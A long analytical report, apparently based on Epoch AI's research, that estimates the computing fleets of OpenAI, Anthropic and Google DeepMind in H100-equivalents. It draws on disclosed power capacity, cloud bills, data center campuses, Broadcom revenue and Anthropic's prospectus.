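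The allowance for other IT equipment is one of the largest sources of error. Epoch AI's range for it is 1.00 to 1.35. The low end would raise the number of chips by 14%, and the high end would cut it by 16%. The deployment lag matters about as much. OpenAI's figures presumably describe capacity already in service, but the lag still affects which chips Epoch thinks OpenAI was installing. If the lag was two quarters rather than one, more of the chips OpenAI added in 2025 were Hoppers. According to Epoch, uncertainty about the lag changes computing power per megawatt by −17% to +16%.

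Epoch also assumes the true total could be anywhere from 10% below to 20% above the figure OpenAI disclosed. The 10% chance that OpenAI meant facility power adds only low values, so it lowers the bottom of the interval much more than the central estimate.

### Checking the estimate against cloud bills

OpenAI's spending offers a check that doesn't use its power figures. The company reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI first estimates the run rate, the annual pace of spending at a given moment, at the end of each year. It then divides that by the cost of renting one H100e for a year:

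H100e = run rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

If spending grew at a steady exponential rate, the run rate was about $10.2 billion at the end of 2024 and $24.4 billion at the end of 2025. Epoch's results then imply prices of roughly $2.30 and $1.70 per H100e-hour, respectively.

| Date | From power (90% interval) | From cloud spending (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| End-2024 | 386,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) |
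| End-2025 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |

The estimates for 2025 differ by 6%, but the spending estimate for 2024 is 31% higher than the power estimate. Prices could explain much of the 2024 gap. If the power estimate of 386,000 H100e is right, OpenAI was paying about $3 per H100e-hour at the end of 2024. One-year H100 rentals cost roughly that much in 2023 and fell to the low $2s during 2024, so a company with long contracts may still have been paying the old price for many of its chips. Old contracts mattered less by the end of 2025, because OpenAI had added more than three-quarters of its computing power that year.

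The run rate for 2024 could also be wrong, since Epoch infers it from yearly totals. A run rate of $8 billion instead of $10.2 billion would lower the spending-based estimate to about 400,000 H100-equivalents. But OpenAI's power capacity tripled that year, so its spending probably rose steeply too. Since it spent $6.8 billion over the whole year, its run rate by the end was likely much higher than $8 billion.

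Epoch relies on the power estimate because OpenAI disclosed its capacity directly and the calculation needs fewer assumptions. The power and spending estimates match closely for 2025, which is encouraging, but with intervals this wide the match is partly luck. Cloud spending also doesn't rule out reading the disclosed capacity as facility power. At a PUE of 1.4, that reading gives 1.2 million H100e, which is within the spending-based range, near the bottom.

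In its annual report for the year ending January 2026, Nvidia says that "one AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. OpenAI describes itself in those words. A fleet of 1.74 million H100e would be about 13% of everything Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. That easily fits Nvidia's description, but the description is too vague to test the estimate more closely.

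### Altman's million GPUs

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X on July 20, 2025, that the company would have "well over 1 million GPUs brought online" by the end of the year. Tom's Guide's *Why OpenAI wants 100 million GPUs* (2025) reproduces the post. Altman's forecast was in physical GPUs, so Epoch's estimate has to be converted to the same unit before the two can be compared.

Epoch's figures imply that OpenAI had about 1.48 Hoppers for every Blackwell at the end of 2025. One Blackwell and 1.48 Hoppers total 4.01 H100e, so these 2.48 GPUs average 1.62 H100e each. Dividing 1.74 million H100e by 1.62 gives about 1.08 million GPUs. The ratio excludes the older A100s. If OpenAI still had all of them, including them would raise the total to nearly 1.2 million GPUs.

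The estimate therefore fits Altman's forecast, although "well over" slightly overstates it. He may have expected more chips than arrived. He may also have counted each Blackwell as two, as Jensen Huang did when he said 6 million had shipped. Counting that way would raise the total by more than 400,000, to about 1.6 million.

If OpenAI's 1.9 GW were facility power, the same calculation with a PUE of 1.4 would give only about 830,000 GPUs, even including the A100s. Altman's statement therefore supports the IT power reading, but only weakly, because he was predicting five months ahead and had an interest in making the fleet sound large.

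### Models that run on other companies' clouds

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's power figures probably exclude the chips Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models on its cloud service, Azure. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that including them might raise OpenAI's total by around 25%, and by 50% at most. In documentation published in September, it treats 25% as a high estimate. An extra 25% would add about 440,000 H100e and bring the total to 2.18 million.

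The case for counting these chips as part of OpenAI's fleet has been weaker since April 2026, when OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their agreement and OpenAI stopped receiving a share of the revenue from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models. Before 2026, OpenAI received 20% of that revenue, so it earned money from these chips, though much less than from the chips it rents. They would still belong in an estimate of how much of the world's computing power runs OpenAI's models.

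Anthropic, by contrast, pays for the chips that run Claude for its cloud partners' customers, so reports of its computing costs probably include them already. It books all the revenue from the partners' sales of Claude and then gives them a share.

The revenue shares Anthropic pays its cloud partners give a rough idea of how many chips are used for sales through them. Anthropic reportedly paid them $360 million in 2025, and it is said to give them about half of its gross margin on these sales. If the gross margin is between 40% and 80% of revenue, the partners receive between 20% and 40% of revenue, which implies total sales of $0.9 to $1.8 billion. Epoch AI estimates roughly $1 billion, or 20 to 25% of Anthropic's revenue from running its models. But research and training accounted for most of Anthropic's computing costs that year, so the chips used for those sales were only about 10% of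 its total.

OpenAI has disputed Anthropic's accounting, estimating that OpenAI's own rules would have reduced Anthropic's $30 billion annualized revenue in early 2026 by $8 billion. The difference in accounting also makes the two developers' chip counts look closer than they are. Epoch's central estimate for Anthropic at the end of 2025 is 1.19 million H100e, so OpenAI appears to have 1.5 times as many. Excluding the chips behind cloud partners' sales for both companies raises the ratio to about 1.6. Including them for both raises it to about 1.8, if Microsoft's chips add the full 25%.

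### Research and serving users

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI divided its 2025 computing power roughly evenly between inference for its users and research and development, which includes training new models. That is nearly 900,000 H100e for each at the end of the year. With around one billion users, OpenAI had about one H100e of inference capacity for every 1,100 users.

Research and development took a larger share in 2024, and most of that went to experiments rather than the final training runs of models OpenAI released. Counting only the chips used to train its best-known models would therefore have missed much of its research fleet.

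The even split comes from reported spending over the whole year. OpenAI spent about $8 billion on computing power for research and development, half of its total spending on computing power. The split of chips on December 31 may have been different. Friar writes that OpenAI trains its leading models on premium hardware and serves high-volume work on cheaper systems, so equal spending need not mean equal computing power.

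### The Abilene campus

The Abilene campus is the only Stargate site known to be running, and its chips are easier to count than the rest of OpenAI's fleet. Crusoe, an AI infrastructure company, built the campus, and Oracle owns the chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* uses satellite and drone images, regulatory filings and company statements to date the opening of the campus's eight buildings.

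| Date | Buildings in operation | IT power | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 26, 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | 127,000 |
| December 24, 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | 255,000 |
| May 23, 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | 509,000 |
| September 10, 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | 764,000 |
| November 1, 2026 (estimated) | 8 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |

At the end of 2025, Abilene provided about 15% of OpenAI's computing power and used 11% of its electricity. The rest of the computing power was spread over sites that outsiders can't easily link to OpenAI, so Epoch doesn't estimate the fleet by adding up campuses. The timeline shows only one building running in September 2025, so the 250,000 H100e mentioned earlier as installed by then may have included chips that weren't yet in use.

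Satellite images can also lead to overestimates. On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI reported that four buildings were probably running, since all four looked complete from above. Five days later, Oracle wrote that 200 MW was operational, which is two buildings' worth. Epoch AI then moved its estimated opening date for the other two to late May. Its earlier capacity estimate had been twice the true figure, an error of about 255,000 H100e. The images had shown fewer cars parked beside the new buildings than beside the two already in use, a clue that the new ones were not running yet.

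The September figure is more reliable because Oracle told investors on September 10 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, to its customer. Oracle gave no date for the other two, so Epoch estimated November 1 from the pace of earlier construction.

### What is known about 2026

OpenAI does not appear to have published a total for its operational capacity in 2026. In April, it said in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had passed its goal of securing 10 GW in the United States. But that goal covered capacity due by 2029, and only one of the seven Stargate sites, Abilene, was operating at the time. OpenAI has also filed for a stock market listing, which would normally require detailed disclosures, but the filing was confidential, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

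The four buildings that Oracle delivered at Abilene between January and September added 509,000 H100e. If OpenAI kept the rest of its fleet, it had at least roughly 2.25 million H100e by September 10, and at least about 2.5 million once the last two buildings opened. The actual number is probably much higher, because OpenAI planned to roughly triple its spending on computing power in 2026 and also rents from many other sites.

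The next estimate from power will be harder to make. Through 2025, Epoch could treat the fleet as almost entirely Nvidia chips and take the mix from Nvidia's sales. But *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) lists AMD, Amazon, Broadcom and Cerebras among OpenAI's suppliers and reports test results for Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip of its own, which is designed for inference. Once non-Nvidia chips make up a large part of the fleet, a new figure in gigawatts will be less informative about OpenAI's computing power unless the company also discloses which chips it uses.

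## Anthropic's fleet, estimated from a memo, cloud bills and one campus

The gigawatt figure that analysts use for Anthropic comes from its main rival, OpenAI, which estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2025. Analysts can check that figure against press reports of Anthropic's cloud bills, Project Rainier, a data center campus in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic, and, since October 2026, the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, which includes what the company pays for computing.

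### OpenAI's memo

In an April 2026 investor memo, OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW for 2025, 3 to 4 GW by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 GW by the end of 2027, according to taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. OpenAI compared these figures with its own capacity, which the memo gave as 1.9 GW, and with its much larger plans.

OpenAI had a stake in the comparison. Ghaffary reports in *OpenAI tells investors it has computing advantage over Anthropic* that the memo followed Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, a more powerful model, while Anthropic was considering going public. OpenAI was also moving toward a listing, according to Quartz. Critics had said OpenAI was spending too much on data centers, and it used the memo to argue that the spending had paid off and that Anthropic had been too cautious.

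If that interest distorted the 1.4 GW figure, it probably made Anthropic look smaller than it was. OpenAI could also have been wrong in either direction, because it was estimating another company's capacity, and neither Ghaffary nor taekim explains how it made the estimate. In response to Bloomberg's questions, Anthropic neither confirmed nor disputed the number, but pointed to an earlier statement from its chief financial officer about a "disciplined approach to scaling infrastructure".

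Epoch AI therefore allows for more error than for OpenAI's own disclosure. Its 90% range for Anthropic's IT power is about 1.0 to 1.9 GW, with a central value of 1,377 MW. The low end covers most of the risk that OpenAI meant facility power rather than IT power. Epoch is much more confident that OpenAI had the larger fleet, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money in 2025.

### Converting power for a mixed fleet

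OpenAI's fleet was almost all Nvidia, so its chips could be inferred from Nvidia's sales. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, and a megawatt of each provides a different amount of computing power. Epoch AI uses these values for the end of 2025:

| Chips | H100e per megawatt of IT power | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 | 754 | 0.656 H100e and about 871 watts per chip |
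| Nvidia | 945 | the mix of Hoppers and Blackwells estimated for OpenAI |
| TPU | 1,009 | Google's fleet from the fifth TPU generation on |

The Nvidia and TPU values are so close that Epoch treats both as one group, with 977 H100e per megawatt. The calculation then needs only the share of Anthropic's power that went to Trainium2, which Epoch puts at 52%. It also raises the Trainium2 value by 1%, the midpoint of its uncertainty about that chip's power draw, because Amazon hasn't published official specifications. The average for the fleet is:

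(0.52 × 754 × 1.01) + (0.48 × 977) = 865 H100e per megawatt

Multiplying by the power gives the size of the fleet:

1,377 MW × 865 H100e per MW = about 1.19 million H100e

The 90% interval is 0.84 to 1.72 million. Applying the Nvidia efficiency value of 945 to the whole fleet would have given 1.30 million, about 9% more. Raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%, from 1.3 million to 1.11 million. The power figure matters far more. If efficiency stays at 865 and only power varies over Epoch's range, the estimate runs from 0.86 to 1.63 million H100e, which is most of the full interval. The estimate's accuracy therefore depends mainly on how well OpenAI knows Anthropic's power capacity.

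### Project Rainier

Amazon's Indiana campus is the largest part of Anthropic's fleet that outsiders can locate. Epoch AI estimates it had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e, at the end of 2025. At 871 watts each, those chips need about 610 MW. Press reports widely describe the campus as built for Anthropic, so Epoch presumes Anthropic is its only or main user.

Another large Amazon data center, in Mississippi, has around 200,000 H100e. At least one industry analyst claims that it also contains Trainium chips for Anthropic, though it's less certain that Anthropic has the whole site. Epoch concludes that the two campuses gave Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000 H100e.

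The campuses also explain why Epoch's Trainium2 share is close to half. Indiana alone accounts for 44% of the 1,377 MW. If the Mississippi site holds only Trainium2s, it needs about 265 MW, which brings the two sites to 64%. A share near half also fits Amazon's total. Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2s would draw about 1.2 GW, so if Trainium2 made up half of Anthropic's 1.4 GW, Anthropic had about 58% of them, which is plausible because it is by far the largest outside customer for these chips.

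In an April 2026 announcement with Amazon, Anthropic gave its own count, writing that it was using "over one million Trainium2 chips", which is at least 656,000 H100e. This fits the campus estimates, since Indiana and Mississippi together would have had about a million chips at the end of 2025 and Amazon was still adding more. Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus gained around 200,000 H100e in the first half of 2026, or about 300,000 chips if they were Trainium2s, which would bring that campus alone to roughly a million chips. SemiAnalysis had expected Amazon's largest Trainium campus to have just under a million.

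The Trainium2s are therefore the best-established part of Anthropic's fleet, but they make up less than half of the end-2025 estimate. The remaining H100e, about 650,000, are TPUs and Nvidia GPUs spread over other sites. Epoch's estimate has no comparable count of these chips and derives their number by subtraction from the 1.4 GW. If OpenAI overestimated Anthropic's power by a few hundred megawatts, the evidence from the Indiana campus would not reveal the error.

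### From cloud bills to chips

The news site The Information reported that Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Epoch AI uses these figures for its end-2024 estimate because it has no power figure for that date.

Epoch uses the same method here as it did to check OpenAI's fleet. Spending grew 2.7-fold between the two years. If it grew at a steady exponential rate, Anthropic was spending about $4 billion a year at the end of 2024. Other plausible growth curves give $2.5 billion to $5 billion. Epoch assumes that growth within 2025 was probably somewhat faster than the average rate suggests, so spending started the year lower, at a central estimate of $3.58 billion a year.

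The other input is the price. Epoch assumes that Anthropic paid $1.95 per H100e-hour, slightly less than the going rate for one-year H100 rentals. Anthropic probably had multi-year discounts, and Trainiums and TPUs are cheaper. On the other hand, the reported bills may include services other than chips, which would raise the effective price. These inputs give:

$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760) = about 209,000 H100e

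The 90% interval is 145,000 to 298,000 H100e. The true number may be below the middle of that range, because the spending method gave 31% more chips for OpenAI at the same date than an estimate based on its disclosed power. If the method overestimates Anthropic's fleet by the same proportion, Anthropic had about 160,000 H100e.

The estimates suggest that Anthropic's fleet grew 5.7-fold during 2025, compared with 4.5-fold for OpenAI's. But the 2024 estimate for Anthropic comes from cloud bills and the 2025 estimate from the memo, so any mismatch between the two methods would overstate or understate Anthropic's growth.

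### Three-quarters of the power for 42% of the money

The memo and the cloud bills are hard to reconcile. Anthropic had about 74% as much power as OpenAI at the end of 2025, but spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year. It spent $6.8 billion, the same amount OpenAI spent in 2024, and OpenAI ended 2024 with an estimated 386,000 to 506,000 H100e. Based on the memo's power figures, Anthropic would have ended 2025 with two to three times as many H100e for the same annual spending.

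Epoch AI offers several possible explanations. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, in which case the annual bill would understate the year-end fleet. Its chips may be cheaper or do less computing per watt. There may also be a large accounting difference between the power figure and the reported bills. The newer financial data makes it possible to estimate how much some of these factors contribute.

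Growth late in 2025 explains little. *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Yicai, reports that compute and infrastructure costs in Anthropic's prospectus were $18.81 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up 329% from a year earlier. That implies about $4.4 billion for the first nine months of 2025. If the total for 2025 was $6.8 billion, costs in the last quarter were about $2.4 billion, an annual rate of $9.6 billion. Costs in the first quarter of 2026 were about $3.3 billion, an annual rate of $13.2 billion. The annual rate on December 31 was presumably between those two, at around $11.3 billion, or 46% of OpenAI's $24.4 billion. This assumes that the costs in the prospectus and the bills reported by The Information cover roughly the same things.

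Because of its Trainium2s, Anthropic gets somewhat less computing power from each megawatt than OpenAI does, so it has 74% of OpenAI's electrical power but 68% of its H100e.

That still leaves Anthropic with 68% of OpenAI's computing power for 46% of OpenAI's spending. If both fleet estimates are right, Anthropic was paying about $1.08 per H100e-hour and OpenAI about $1.60. A discount of a third is possible for a customer that uses so many Trainiums and TPUs, especially since Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic. But the discount on Trainium would have to be steep. If the TPUs and Nvidia GPUs cost $1.30 per H100e-hour, the Trainium2s would have had to cost only about $0.80.

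The fleet may have been smaller than 1.19 million H100e. SemiAnalysis surveyed GPU rental prices in August 2025, and Epoch AI converts the three-year contract prices to between $1.30 and $1.60 per H100e-hour. At those prices, $11.3 billion a year rents 0.8 to 1.0 million H100e. The estimate is also lower if OpenAI's 1.4 GW figure for Anthropic is facility power. With a PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, Anthropic then had 1.0 to 1.17 GW of IT power, or roughly 0.87 to 1.0 million H100e.

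A fleet of about 1 million H100e would fit the evidence better than 1.19 million. It would require only a modest discount, be large enough to include the Trainium2s in Indiana and Mississippi plus at least 300,000 H100e of other chips, and fall well inside Epoch's interval. The main argument against it is that OpenAI would then have overstated Anthropic's capacity in a memo meant to show how little Anthropic had.

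### What the prospectus adds for 2026

*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) cites Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus a company must publish to list its shares in the United States. It reports that computing was Anthropic's largest operating expense, at $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, when revenue was $11.6 billion. A November amendment added the third quarter, when compute and infrastructure cost about $9.86 billion, or 58% of revenue, according to 吕. That quarter's spending exceeded the reported total for 2024 and 2025 combined.

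Anthropic still rents almost everything, so these costs can be converted to chips the same way as the older cloud bills. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year, about a twentieth of its computing costs.

The table below gives rough estimates of the average fleet in each quarter, which do not come from Epoch AI or Anthropic. Each estimate is the quarter's cost multiplied by four, then divided by the price of renting one H100e for a year.

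| Quarter of 2026 | Compute cost | Annual rate | Fleet at $1.50 an hour | Fleet at $2.00 | Fleet at $2.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $3.3 billion | $13.2 billion | 1.00 million H100e | 0.75 million | 0.60 million |
| Second | $5.6 billion | $22.4 billion | 1.70 million | 1.28 million | 1.02 million |
| Third | $9.86 billion | $39.4 billion | 3.00 million | 2.25 million | 1.80 million |

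The right price differs by quarter. For the first quarter, $2.50 is too high because it implies a fleet smaller than just the Trainium2s Anthropic was using in April. Even $2.00 would leave only about 100,000 H100e for all its TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. A price of $1.50 or less fits better, as the 2025 estimates suggest.

By the third quarter, Anthropic was paying more. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that $5.0 billion of the quarter's computing was under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than its multi-year contracts. Those commitments made up about half of the quarter's computing bill. Anthropic's lease of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2, at $1.25 billion a month, shows how high recent prices can be. At $2.50 per H100e per hour, that sum would rent about 685,000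 H100e, but Colossus 1 has only about 280,000.

It therefore makes sense to convert the two halves of the third-quarter bill separately. At $1.25 per H100e-hour, the long-term half would have paid for about 1.8 million H100e. At $2.50, the short-term half would have added 0.9 million, for a total of 2.7 million. At $5.00, it would have added less than 0.5 million, for a total of about 2.2 million. Both totals are averages for the quarter, so they best describe mid-August.

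These prices are assumptions, but the range of 2.2 to 2.7 million H100e looks reasonable. At about 1,000 H100e per megawatt, a ratio that allows for newer chips, that is 2.2 to 2.7 GW. Anthropic would then be on course for the 3 to 4 GW that OpenAI predicted for the end of 2026. Its fleet would also have roughly doubled since the end of 2025, while its run rate more than tripled.

The prospectus contains another sign that each dollar spent on computing was buying less. Anthropic earned about $2.07 for every dollar of computing costs in the second quarter, but only about $1.70 in the third, according to FutureSearch's *Anthropic Revenue, ARR and Valuation Forecast, 2026 to 2027* (2026). Anthropic also cut its prices, but *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this reduced revenue by only about $600 million. Without those cuts, the ratio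 would still have fallen to about $1.78. Higher chip prices can explain much of the remaining drop, although Anthropic may also have put more of its computing into research, which brings in no immediate revenue.

### Research and serving customers

Most of Anthropic's computing budget goes to research and development. Its computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates that less than a third of that, or less than $3 billion, went to serving customers. The company's revenue in the same period was $16.3 billion.

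OpenAI, by comparison, used about half of its computing power for research in 2025, so the two developers' research fleets may be closer in size than their total fleets. If research took between half and two-thirds of Anthropic's computing power at the end of 2025, its research fleet was about 600,000 to 800,000 H100e, based on the central estimate of 1.19 million for the total fleet. With a total fleet of 1 million, the range would be 500,000 to 670,000. OpenAI had nearly 900,000 H100e for research.

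Shares of spending only approximate shares of chips. If Anthropic serves customers on its cheaper chips, serving them takes up a larger share of the fleet than of the bill. The split may also have changed in the third quarter. High demand had made it hard for Anthropic to keep its services online in the spring, so it may have bought some of the expensive short-term capacity for its customers.

The S-1 also shows that 48% of first-half revenue came from sales through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud marketplaces, according to FutureSearch. The fleets in the table include the chips used for those sales. Leaving them out would probably lower the totals by no more than about 16%, because less than a third of the bill went to serving customers. This assumes that the chips for marketplace sales cost about as much per dollar of revenue as those for Anthropic's direct sales.

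### Up to a million TPUs

In October 2025, Anthropic announced that it would gain access to up to a million of Google's TPUs. If all were TPUv7s, at 2.3 H100e each, they would add 2.3 million H100e, nearly twice the central estimate for Anthropic's fleet at the end of that year. The one-million figure is an upper limit on future capacity, though outsiders sometimes mistake such figures for chips already in use. Epoch AI's end-2025 estimate leaves only about 650,000 H100e for TPUs and Nvidia GPUs combined.

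Some of the expansion was under way by August 12, 2026, when the first racks of a large TPU order were going into service. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a $34.5 billion loan for the order, which totals more than 1 GW. A company created for the deal buys the systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lenders release the money as equipment arrives, in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, and Epoch expects them to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027. That is about 70% of the loan, so if deliveries keep pace with payments, a substantial part of this capacity won't be running until well into 2027.

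At the usual conversion of 600,000 TPUv7s per gigawatt, the systems would contain somewhat more than 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100e. It isn't clear how many of them count toward the million.

Fluidstack, a cloud company, is leasing five data centers for Anthropic with a combined 1.43 GW of IT power, from 168 MW at Abernathy to 430 MW at Meridian Arc. Developers borrowed about $15.2 billion for the sites before construction began, and Fluidstack starts paying rent only as the developers deliver the capacity. In principle, outsiders could use those rent payments to date each addition, much as they can use Oracle's statements for OpenAI's campus in Abilene.

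In its April announcement, Anthropic said it expected "nearly 1GW total" of Trainium2 and Trainium3 capacity to come online by the end of 2026. It is unclear whether this includes the million Trainium2s already in use, which draw about 0.87 GW. If so, Amazon had little left to add in 2026; otherwise, Anthropic's Trainium capacity would more than double within the year.

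## Google DeepMind's share of Google's fleet

Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Google DeepMind uses chips from its parent company's fleet. Google owns more AI computing power than any other firm, but also needs it for cloud customers, search and advertising. An estimate for DeepMind therefore requires estimating Google's total and the share that goes to the lab. Broadcom's accounts are fairly good evidence of the total, but the share is largely guesswork.

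### What Google owns

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Google owned TPUs equivalent to 3.73 million H100s (90% interval 3.07 to 4.55 million) and Nvidia chips equivalent to 1.23 million (0.95 to 1.58 million). The combined estimate is 4.98 million H100e, about a quarter of the world total. TPUs made up three-quarters of Google's fleet, while the other hyperscalers got most of their computing power from Nvidia chips.

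The interval for the total is 4.25 to 5.85 million, assuming that errors in the two counts are unrelated and so partly cancel. If both counts were too high or too low together, the range would be about 4.0 to 6.1 million.

The Nvidia figure comes from Google's estimated 9% share of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025. Google had ordered 400,000 GB200s, worth about $15 billion, by August 2024, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. Those chips alone would be about 1 million H100e, more than the 0.8 million by which Google's Nvidia fleet is estimated to have grown in 2025. Cloud companies canceled or delayed some early GB200 orders because racks overheated, which could explain the difference. If Google received the full order in 2025, the Nvidia count is too low.

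### Counting TPUs from Broadcom's revenue

Google doesn't publish how many TPUs it has, but Broadcom, which sells them to Google, reports its sales. Google designs the overall architecture of each TPU, then Broadcom produces the physical design and orders the chips from the manufacturer, TSMC. Epoch AI estimates how much Google paid Broadcom and divides that by the average price of a TPU.

Broadcom had $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2024 fiscal year. Its executives have said that custom accelerators bring in 65 to 70% of this revenue and networking chips the rest, so accelerators accounted for about $8 to $8.5 billion. Google and Meta were the main buyers of these accelerators that year. Meta reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom, which leaves roughly $7 to $7.5 billion for Google.

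In fiscal 2025, Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $20 billion, of which about $13 billion came from custom accelerators. Google accounted for around 90% of the custom accelerator revenue, or $12 billion. A second estimate comes from Google's capital spending, which rose by about 75% that year. If spending on TPUs rose at the same rate, Google paid Broadcom $12 to $13 billion. Other analysts estimate $11 to $13 billion, though they probably rely on much of the same evidence.

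Broadcom doesn't publish its prices, so Epoch's model adds up the cost of making each TPU: the silicon, the memory, the packaging that joins them, and parts such as the circuit board. It then allows for Broadcom's gross margin, the part of the price left after production costs:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

The model uses margins of 50 to 65%. A TPUv7 that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at a 50% margin and about $14,300 at 65%. The table shows the model's median prices, and the last two columns convert them to computing power using Google's published 8-bit speeds.

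| TPU | Production cost | Median price to Google | H100e per chip | H100e per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,700 | 0.20 | 74 |
| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $6,000 | 0.46 | 77 |
| v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $4,100 | 0.93 | 226 |
| v7 | $4,600–5,500 | $12,000 | 2.33 | 194 |

A dollar spent on v6e chips bought about three times as much computing power as a dollar spent on v5e chips, so the estimate depends heavily on when Broadcom switched from one to the other. Neither Google nor Broadcom discloses the timing. Epoch bases its model on product announcements and conversations with experts, who say that TPU production usually switches quickly to a new chip, without several quarters of overlap.

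In January 2026, Epoch AI raised its estimate of TPU computing power by 36% after assuming faster switches to new TPUs and slightly lower margins. These changes raised the estimated number of chips by only 5% and their total cost by 3%. Broadcom's revenue limits how much Google could have spent, but it is much weaker evidence of how much computing power Google got for the money.

The price of the TPUv7 is also uncertain. One research firm estimated it at $8,000, but two other sources estimated $12,000 and $13,000, close to Epoch's median. At $8,000, the same money would have bought 50% more chips than at $12,000. The difference mattered little for most of 2025, because the TPUv7 entered production only in the second half of the year, but it will matter more for 2026.

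Google received roughly 2 million TPUs in each of 2024 and 2025. The 2025 chips cost $12 billion, an average of $6,000 each, and Epoch's totals imply that they provided an average of about 1.4 H100e each. Both averages lie between the values for the v6e and the v7, as expected in a year when Broadcom made mostly v6es and then added v7s.

The count leaves out older TPUs because Epoch AI's data starts with Broadcom's fiscal quarter beginning October 31, 2022. This probably makes little difference, since even half a million missing TPU v4s would add only about 70,000 H100e, or 2% of Google's TPU computing power.

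### From Google's fleet to DeepMind's

Some of the chips Google owned at the end of 2025 weren't running yet. Allowing for the time between sale and installation, Epoch AI estimates that 69% were in operation, with a range of 55 to 88%. It then estimates that DeepMind had the use of 46% of those:

4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46 = about 1.58 million H100e

The 90% interval is 1.01 to 2.55 million H100-equivalents. The estimate covers chips used for research, for training, and for running DeepMind's models for users, including the Gemini models in Google's products.

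The 46% estimate starts from a 2025 statement by Anat Ashkenazi, chief financial officer of Google's parent company, Alphabet. She said Google expected to allocate around half of its computing capacity to Google Cloud that year. In February 2026, the company said that "just over half" of its machine learning computing power would go to Cloud that year.

The Cloud half isn't all for outside customers. Google Cloud also sells access to Gemini to businesses, and the chips that run Gemini for them count toward DeepMind's total. The internal half contains DeepMind's research, the Gemini chatbot for consumers and the AI summaries in Google Search, as well as work that has little to do with DeepMind, such as choosing advertisements. Epoch's central guesses are that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the Cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

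(0.50 × 0.35) + (0.50 × 0.57) = 0.46

Applied to a running fleet of 3.42 million H100e, these shares give the following breakdown:

| Part of Google's running fleet | Total | Used for DeepMind | Other uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 1.71 million H100e | 0.60 million | 1.11 million |
| Internal | 1.71 million | 0.97 million | 0.74 million |
| Both | 3.42 million | 1.57 million | 1.85 million |

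Half of Google's fleet is for Cloud and half is for internal use. DeepMind has more than half of the fleet only if Gemini uses more of the Cloud half than other work uses of the internal half. In a May 2026 article, Epoch AI guessed that the other internal work was larger, which puts DeepMind slightly below half.

### DeepMind's part of Cloud

There is no direct evidence on how many chips run Gemini for businesses, so the 35% comes from comparing Google with its rivals. The investment firm Menlo Ventures ranks Anthropic first in sales of AI models to businesses, followed by OpenAI and Google. Epoch AI is cautious about the firm's market share figures but agrees with the order. Anthropic probably used fewer than 1 million H100e to serve all its customers at the end of 2025, so Google probably used fewer than that for its business customers. That would be at most 58% of the Cloud half.

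Comparing Google with Anthropic may justify a lower estimate for DeepMind. If Anthropic used half to two-thirds of its 1.19 million H100e for research, it had only about 400,000 to 600,000 left to serve customers. Epoch guesses that Google had 600,000 for business customers alone, even though it sold less to them than Anthropic did. Google may need more chips for each dollar of sales, for example if it charges less. But if Gemini used 25% of Cloud's half of the fleet instead of 35%, DeepMind's total would fall to about 1.4 million H100e.

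Outside customers also need a large part of Cloud. Anthropic alone may have rented several hundred thousand H100e from Google.

### DeepMind's part of the internal half

Alphabet reports an expense called "Alphabet-level activities", which it says primarily reflects shared AI research and development. The expense also includes philanthropy, some legal and personnel costs, and certain fines. It rose from $9.2 billion in 2023 to $10.5 billion in 2024 and $16.76 billion in 2025, and was $5.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI infers that Google was spending perhaps $15 to $20 billion a year on AI research and development at the end of 2025.

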